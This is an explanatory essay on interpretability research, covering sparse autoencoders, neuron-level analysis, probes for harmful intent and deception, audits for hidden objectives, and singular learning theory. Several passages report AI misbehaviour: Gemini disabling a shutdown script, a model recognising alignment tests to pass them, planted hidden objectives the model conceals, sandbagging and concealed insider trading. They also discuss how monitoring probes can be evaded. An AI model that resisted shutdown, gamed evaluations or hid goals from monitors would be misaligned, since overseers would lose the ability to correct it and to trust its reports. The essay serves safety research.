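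*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the leading explanation. A network with 1,000 neurons that gave each concept its own neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts, but it would perform better if it could represent more. In superposition, the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a pattern across many neurons for each concept and letting the patterns overlap.

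Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Suppose the activations of the two neurons are the coordinates of a point on a flat surface, and the five concepts are arrows from the centre, spaced 72 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a later part of the network measures how far the point lies along that concept's arrow. If only "apple" is present, the apple reading is 1. The readings for the two neighbouring concepts are $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, and those for the two on the far side are $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and turns negative results into zero, only the apple reading stays above zero.

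This breaks down when two concepts occur together. Suppose "dog" and "heart" are the arrows on either side of "apple". Each of them reads $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, while "apple" reads $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62$. After the subtraction, "apple" is the only concept left, although it was not in the input. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in most texts. It also works better with more dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of arrows that are almost at right angles to one another.

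If networks do this, individual neurons are the wrong thing to study. A network would work about equally well with many different arrangements of arrows, so which concepts share a neuron reveals little about how the network works.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers responded by training a second network to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations $x$ from some point in a model, converts them into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

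$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the arrow for one feature, and training usually holds its length at 1. The loss function has two parts:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding $x$. The second penalises every active feature, which pushes the SAE during training to represent each set of activations with few features. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features and bigger errors. Nothing in this loss refers to human concepts, but researchers hope that the few features used from a large dictionary will tend to be ones people can recognise.

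*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) applied this to a one-layer language model. A person rated how interpretable the model's neurons and the SAE's features were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, and the features scored far higher. The following year, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned it up strongly, the model began to claim to be the bridge. This showed that the feature influences the model's behaviour as well as correlating with it. SAEs have since performed disappointingly on several practical tasks, which led some groups to lower their ambitions.

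### Attribution graphs

A dictionary of features resembles a list of a program's variables. To predict what a model will do, researchers also need to know how one feature leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, proposed attribution graphs for this. They first train a relative of the SAE, called a transcoder, to imitate what a model's neurons do while using only a small number of readable features. They run the model on a single prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. Each feature then affects later ones in a simple additive way, and the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

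$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths between them. The graph contains the features as nodes and these effects as arrows, with extra nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The researchers prune the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One case concerns hallucination, in which a model confidently states invented facts. Claude answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it didn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name.

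The graphs suggested that the model declines to answer by default. Its "can't answer" features are active for almost any question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. When the model was asked about Michael Batkin, nothing suppressed them. The researchers then artificially activated the familiar-name features while asking about him, and the model said that he plays chess.

This mechanism predicts that the model is likely to make things up when asked about people whose names it recognises but about whom it knows little. This fits one of the paper's examples, in which the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named a famous one that he did not write. A tester could have found this failure by trial and error, but knowing the mechanism narrows down where to look.

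Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so to make a general claim, researchers have to find the same features serving the same function on many other prompts.

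### Networks trained to be readable

OpenAI researchers tried making the network simpler during training instead of untangling it afterwards. In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron reads from and writes to every channel. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, the model is less able to spread one computation across many parts.

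The researchers then gave these models simple Python coding tasks and deleted everything the model didn't need for each one. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it. One neuron responded to any quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head used the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determined which closing mark the model produced.

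Researchers used another circuit to predict a failure. Python lists can sit inside other lists, so the model had to produce either one closing bracket or two. It chose between them by averaging a signal from the opening brackets across the text so far. Averaging over more text weakens the signal, so the researchers expected the model to miss the outer bracket when a list was long, and it did. This is a small example of how reverse-engineering could reveal failures before anyone sees them.

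Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble making them larger without losing the readable circuits. They also did preliminary work on "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one, so that the readable model might help explain an existing one.

### Cammarata's rereading of the neuron

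SAEs and sparse training both assume that the neurons of an ordinary network are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, helped establish that view but withdrew it on 15 October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and his colleagues misread the early evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study neurons directly. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

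He begins with the neuron for cats and cars. He had seen its grid of images hundreds of times, but this time he looked for one thing they might have in common and decided it was a V shape. A cat's pointed face has one, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. "V shape" predicts the neuron's response to new images better than "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect a response to the pool table. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

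For neurons whose meanings have no such common feature, Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation, in which new meanings branch off from a neuron's original one during training, and further meanings branch off from those. One neuron in a language model started with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that training had combined its meanings at random. Under superposition, concepts share a neuron because they rarely appear together, whereas under recursive generalisation they share it because the network treats them as related.

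Cammarata's best argument concerns what happens when a network has too few neurons, where the two accounts make different predictions. Superposition implies that a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts together. He retrained InceptionV1 at sizes covering a 300-fold range, using architectural improvements that engineers had developed for other reasons. In the smaller versions, neurons instead became coarser, with one neuron covering many kinds of car. In the larger ones, that neuron split into several for specific kinds. He had once found almost nothing he could interpret in the last layer, but he now judges 99–100% of its neurons easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. These are his own judgements of one family of image models, so they are weaker evidence about language models.

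In an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a second audit, of an older model called GPT-2 XL. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

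### Why the percentages are not comparable

The blogger thezvi, who thinks well of the essay, warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures, reported three years apart, do not measure the same thing. The 90% comes from a different model, and it counts poles instead of neurons. If 10% of poles fail the test, anywhere from 10% to 20% of neurons have at least one pole that fails. A neuron with one job at each pole also counts as two successes, even if the jobs are unrelated.

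The GPT-2 XL figures are at least for the same model, and the sample is large enough that chance alone would shift a result of 70% by only about four points either way. But the new audit used an easier test than the 2023 project did. It counts neurons that appear to have one main meaning. The 2023 project had a language model write an explanation for each neuron, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations word by word, so a neuron with a single meaning could still fail if its explanation was poor.

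The result also depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that the Qwen figure changes with the threshold for weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to people connected with him and to the hats his supporters wear. Cammarata included a number only because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers not to treat it as precise. In the smaller sets he examined more closely, the share of neurons that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%.

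### The replies

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His more important objection is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. Hindustan Times gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example illustrates that a correct label for each neuron does not reveal what the network does with combinations of them.

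Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises other replies to the essay that MIT Technology Review reported on 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical explanations of networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

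Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because researchers could label most of a network's neurons and still understand almost nothing of what the network does with them. Cammarata would answer that labels make the rest easier, since each neuron understood limits what its neighbours can be doing. He also expects larger models to help, since their neurons are narrower. In passages that thezvi quotes, he argues that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of finer parts that nobody has named yet. He calls the final step of his argument, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

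### Tests on language models

Potts's October complaint became less fair a month later, when Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes when it responds strongly, which is also when its activity is easiest to describe. But the 2.9% is an average, and it could hide a large change in some rare behaviour.

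They then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The third set of results is the most relevant to prediction. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion words and word fragments of ordinary text. This last test is demanding because the descriptions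 had to work on inputs more extreme than those the researchers had observed.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison and strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a hundred, and the second model is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 10,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flag in six would be right.

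Other groups have reached compatible conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) wrote *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that did most to popularise SAEs. They examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has a single meaning when judged by its output, because it contributes the word "John" in both cases. Judged this way, neurons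 added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

That supports Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable, but it also supports Nanda's complaint that much depends on the definition. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A tendency to deceive would presumably involve at least as many neurons. Predicting it would require knowing how they act together, and Newsroom America reports that Cammarata considers it an open question how important such combinations are.

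## The case for looking inside only where it answers a practical question

A full account of how a model's neurons act together may take many years, if anyone ever produces one, but companies are releasing models now. In a personal essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda withdrew his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He argues that the tools for reading a model's internal computations have faults as serious as those of behavioural tests, because they miss some features and misdescribe others, and nobody has a correct list of features to check them against. He was replying to the old argument that a deceptive model can easily fake its answers but would struggle to fake its internal computations.

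He therefore wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards, and he values an internal method that fails in different cases from the others, even if it is no more accurate. For example, one monitor might read a model's chain of thought and another its activations, with each missing 10% of deceptive actions. Together they would miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same actions.

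### The pragmatic programme

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made this its research policy by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering, partly because it was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. Its researchers now pick a problem that would matter for future systems, such as models that behave differently when tested. They then look for a proxy task, a version of the problem on which they can measure success with a current model. They try simple methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and build complicated ones only when those fail. They would also judge reverse engineering by what it achieves on such tasks.

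One of their investigations did not examine the network's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it not to resist. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. If so, telling the model which instruction took priority should end the resistance, and Gemini did always comply once the prompt put shutdown first. However, Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

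### Linear probes

The simplest tool that does use a network's internals is the linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off a model's activations, such as whether the user intends harm. To train one, researchers collect texts that they have labelled 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. They run the model on each text and record the activations at one layer, often at the last word. If $x$ is this list of activations, the probe computes

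$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so $p$ is an estimate of the probability that the property is present. For example, with two activations, $x = (2, 1)$, weights $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the sum inside the brackets is 1.5 and $p$ is about 0.82.

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

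where $y_i$ is the label of text $i$. The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of a small training set. The language model's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses this information in choosing its answer. Probes also take very little compute to run. A linear probe for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters, has only 3,585 parameters to learn, and the model computes the activations anyway.

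### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Nanda and his colleagues had expected SAEs to produce better probes. An ordinary probe combines thousands of activations and can pick up patterns that merely happen to correlate with the label in the training data. They thought a probe that used only a few readable SAE features would be more likely to learn the intended concept and so generalise better. Nanda co-wrote two studies in 2025 that tested this idea, and neither supported it.

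Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests with harmful intent. Their 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks (additions meant to get round a model's refusals) and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training prompts.

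The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in distribution and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe based on the best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A probe using about 20 SAE features fitted the training data and did well in distribution, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Training an ordinary probe on activations reconstructed by the SAE lowered its performance by only 0.002 in distribution but by 0.048 out of distribution, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

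*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 tasks instead of one, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising which athletes play basketball. It measured whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. The alternatives were a linear probe and four other standard classifiers. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data would have fallen slightly as a result. SAE probes gave no overall advantage when data were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

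Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating sentences or altering names, and ordinary probes generally performed better than SAE probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE probe relied on a feature for living rooms but also on seven others, including one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised its AUC on the altered sentences by 0.024. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recalled that several SAE results had looked promising, but the advantage disappeared when they tried harder to find a good simple method.

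SAEs may be finding the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested them on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Much earlier work had tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, and this result suggests that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence of having found the right features. Real networks may differ from the artificial data.

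SAEs did help find flaws in data. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' dataset, all the questions were harmless and all the harmful prompts were instructions. They discovered this because an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well. If they had not fixed the dataset, their linear probe would probably have learned to look for question marks too, so the SAE contributed to the probe's near-perfect score. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler methods. Google DeepMind reduced its work on SAEs but still recommends them for exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

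### Steering a model that recognises tests

The team's favourite example of its approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they add to or subtract from a model's activations as it runs. They made theirs from one pair of contrasting prompts. If $v$ is the difference between the activations for a prompt that suggests a test and those for one that doesn't, the intervention is

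$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. This partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat this simple vector, despite years of effort to find cleaner directions for concepts.

The 8% is an estimate of what the model would do if it did not recognise a test. This is the case that matters in deployment, and the original tests could not measure it. But the estimate depends on $v$ representing test recognition and little else. If the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, steering with it could have caused the behaviour observed. Google DeepMind's team does not think this happened, but considers it important to check. In work cited by Lee and colleagues, the effect of steering also varied widely from one input to another.

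### Probes for deception

Detecting deception is harder than detecting harmful requests because the evidence has to come from the model's own behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research tried to do this with probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another of Meta's open models. They used two simple kinds of training data: pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, and short role-playing scenarios.

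They then tried the probes in more realistic situations outside the training data. In one, the model had traded on inside information and concealed this from its manager. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. When the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses triggered a false alarm, the best probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo also tried SAE probes on deception and that these did worse than linear ones.

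The probes generalised impressively from such simple training data, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged them inadequate as a robust defence. One reason to agree is that deception may be rare in normal use. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses, the probe would catch about 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The study also used deceptive responses that the researchers had set out to produce, from a model that had no reason to hide anything from a probe.

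A deception probe does not forecast deception either, because it reads activations from a run already under way and can at best detect deception as it happens. A developer can use it to stop an action, but not to learn which future situations will lead the model to deceive. A harmful-intent probe is slightly more useful here because it can give a warning before the model begins its answer, but it does not show whether the model will comply.

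### Probes in deployed models

These limits matter less when a probe is a first check that uses little compute. In 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described systems in which a probe examines all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more compute. That classifier can then remove most of the probe's false alarms.

*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version, which was designed to detect people using Gemini for cyberattacks. Existing probes did badly when they moved from short inputs to very long ones, partly because a few harmful lines have little effect on an average taken over thousands of words. The researchers solved the problem of length by designing new ways to combine a probe's readings across a text, but the probes also needed more varied training data to generalise broadly. This work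 informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifiers to block jailbreaks. The company reported that the system needed about a fortieth of the computation of its baseline classifier and refused only 0.05% of requests in real traffic. Companies are unlikely to run a monitor on every conversation if it is expensive or regularly refuses harmless requests, so these are gains by the standard Nanda's team proposes. In both cases, however, the developers knew what kind of misuse they were looking for and could collect examples of it.

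### Auditing for a hidden objective

An audit is a harder test because the investigators do not know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model and asked other researchers to find it.

The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, even where the grading was faulty. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and trained it not to reveal the objective when asked. The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general rule rather than a list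 of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to reveal the objective. For example, having the model write the user's next message can reveal information that it leaves out of its own answers.

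The successful teams had the training data as well as access to the network's internals, so their success does not show that looking inside made the difference. Google DeepMind notes that a small fraction of the training data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. A company auditing its own model would have the data too, but if an objective arose by accident, the data would probably not include documents describing it.

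Later work has used AI agents as auditors, which allows many more trials. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent investigating the same model identified the planted objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties, which the models do not admit to when asked directly. Some tools for looking inside the model helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts for the model. Several tools that had worked well in isolation did not help the agent. Planted behaviour was also easier to find in models trained on invented documents than in those trained on examples of the behaviour itself.

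These results favour testing over interpretability, but they may understate how much internals can help. One commenter on Nanda's essay points out that researchers who plant a behaviour put little effort into making the model's answers look innocent. AI companies train their products heavily to sound friendly and honest, so a deployed model's answers may reveal less about a hidden behaviour than a test model's answers do, while its internals could still reveal it.

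A successful audit can help predict a model's behaviour as well as detect problems. An auditor who knows only that a model put chocolate in a savoury dish can predict more odd recipes, but one who knows that the model tries to satisfy reward models can predict that it will exploit the next bias it reads about, even if that bias has nothing to do with cooking.

### Failures that nobody has planted

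Each of these tools has worked on failures that researchers already knew about. This worries Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares a method that works for unknown reasons to fixing a program by switching settings until the error goes away, because nobody can tell when the fix will stop working. Someone who understands why a method works is more likely to know which changes to a model would break the method. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods are certain to fail eventually, and that their users merely hope they will last long enough.

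A probe is itself a trained model, so it can be underspecified like any other. Lee and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent either property, and no example in the dataset would show which. Similarly, a deception probe trained on models that were told to lie could have learned to detect the instruction rather than the lie. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would score very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the whole practice of judging interpretability tools by a chosen metric.

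Using a tool can also make it less reliable. If developers keep changing a model until a probe stops firing, they may produce a model that deceives in a way the probe cannot detect. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that this limits how useful pragmatic methods can be, and that a deeper understanding would be harder to evade because developers could correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing a signal of it.

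Nanda's team accepts much of this. It tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy task could differ from the real problem, and to try their tools on different data. It also keeps methods for finding things nobody was looking for. For example, researchers studying hallucination with SAEs came across features much like Claude's familiar-name features, although nobody had labelled any examples of them. This partly answers Gao by showing that a tool can reveal something unexpected even when researchers lack a complete account of the network, though it doesn't show that the same tool would reveal a dangerous goal.

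The pragmatists also doubt that Gao's alternative is achievable. A sceptical reply to his essay argues, as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, that no person could grasp a large model in full. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. The reply adds that if the ambitious camp settles for good but incomplete arguments, its aim is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding he and his colleagues can devise, but he sees this as a reason to keep working on the problem.

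The remaining disagreement is about how science makes progress. One critic of the pragmatic programme doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said beforehand what their theories would be good for, or would have done better by keeping to projects that promised results within ten years. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do, though its members disagree about the right number. The team advises anyone exploring an open question to stop after about two weeks and look for a prediction that would test what they have found.

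## The case for a theory of how training builds structure

Gao and Nanda's team disagree about how much of a trained network researchers need to understand, but both start after training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to start with training itself. They argue that patterns in the training data shape the structure that forms inside a network, and that this structure determines how the network generalises. Someone who understood both links could use the training data to predict how a network will generalise, or choose data that lead it to generalise better.

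### From data to behaviour

Developers make a model behave well mainly by changing the data it trains on. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare this with industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions of a reaction. AI developers have formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's average loss from its size, its data and the computation used to train it, but they have no comparable formulas for its other properties.

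The more of the data a pattern explains, the earlier and more stably networks tend to learn it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that some of these patterns are dangerous. For example, gaining resources or control helps with almost any goal, so a model could pick up that pattern from many kinds of data. A model might also learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and gradually sideline them without openly contradicting anyone. These are hypotheses, and the paper offers no experiment that shows either one happening.

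In CoinRun, the wrong rule fitted the training data as well as the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' central argument is that training can lead to a wrong rule even when it fits slightly worse, so data that uniquely specify the right behaviour may still not produce it. The argument comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades.

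### How a worse fit can win

Most results in singular learning theory concern Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It starts with a prior $\varphi(\theta)$, which spreads probability over all possible parameters, and after $n$ examples it gives each $\theta$ a weight proportional to $e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. The total weight of a region $U$ of parameters is

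$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

This total depends on how well the best parameters in the region fit, and also on how many of their neighbours fit almost as well. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, describes the neighbours. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For small $\varepsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

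$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

If a network has a single parameter and its loss is $\theta^2$, the parameter values whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum run from $-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If its loss is $\theta^4$, the bottom of the curve is flatter and $\lambda = 1/4$. Halving $\varepsilon$ leaves 71% of the range in the first case and 84% in the second. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. In a classical statistical model with $d$ parameters that all matter, $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks can have a much lower LLC because many different parameter settings compute the same function.

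After $n$ examples, most of a region's weight comes from parameters whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the best. Their volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, so $Z_n(U)$ is roughly $e^{-nL_n(u)}\,n^{-\lambda(u)}$, where $u$ is the best point in the region. Taking logarithms gives the main terms of Watanabe's formula:

$$-\log Z_n(U) \approx n\,L_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n$$

The left-hand side is called the free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

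Now let $u$ be a simple solution that is slightly wrong and $v$ a complex one that is right. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is

$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} \approx n\,\big[L_n(v)-L_n(u)\big] + \big[\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)\big]\log n$$

The loss term grows in proportion to $n$, but the complexity term grows only in proportion to $\log n$. Suppose the right solution has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 20 higher than the wrong one. The log-odds of the wrong solution over the right one are then $-0.01n + 20\log n$.

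| Examples | Loss term | Complexity term | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −10 | 138 | 128 |
| 10,000 | −100 | 184 | 84 |
| 19,800 | −198 | 198 | about 0 |
| 30,000 | −300 | 206 | −94 |

At 10,000 examples, the learner assigns almost all the probability to the wrong solution. The right and wrong solutions become equally likely at about 19,800 examples, and by 20,800 the right one is more than 9,000 times as likely as the wrong one.

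When both solutions fit equally well, as in CoinRun, the loss term disappears and the log-odds are $20\log n$. They rise from 138 at a thousand examples to 276 at a million, so more data of the same kind only increase the odds in favor of the simpler rule.

Language models train on far more than 19,800 examples, but the learner can still pick the simple solution, because the loss gap can be tiny when the two solutions differ only in rare cases. Suppose a model has seen a trillion examples and the right solution's LLC is higher by a million. The learner then picks the simple solution if the loss gap is below $10^6 \times \log(10^{12})/10^{12}$, or about 0.000028. An exception that comes up once in 100,000 examples, and adds one unit of loss when the model ignores it, creates a gap of 0.00001, so the learner would still leave it out.

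Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect alignment to suffer from this because human values contain many special cases and fine distinctions. A rough rule that fits most of the training data may need far fewer effective parameters than a rule that captures them. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot, which trades some accuracy for simplicity, could make the problem worse. However, nobody has measured the difference in LLC between, say, an honest model and one that tells evaluators what they want to hear, so the theory does not yet show how large the problem is.

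### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure $V(\varepsilon)$ directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead use an estimator by Lau and colleagues, which explores the neighbourhood of the trained parameters $\theta^*$ and measures how much the loss rises there:

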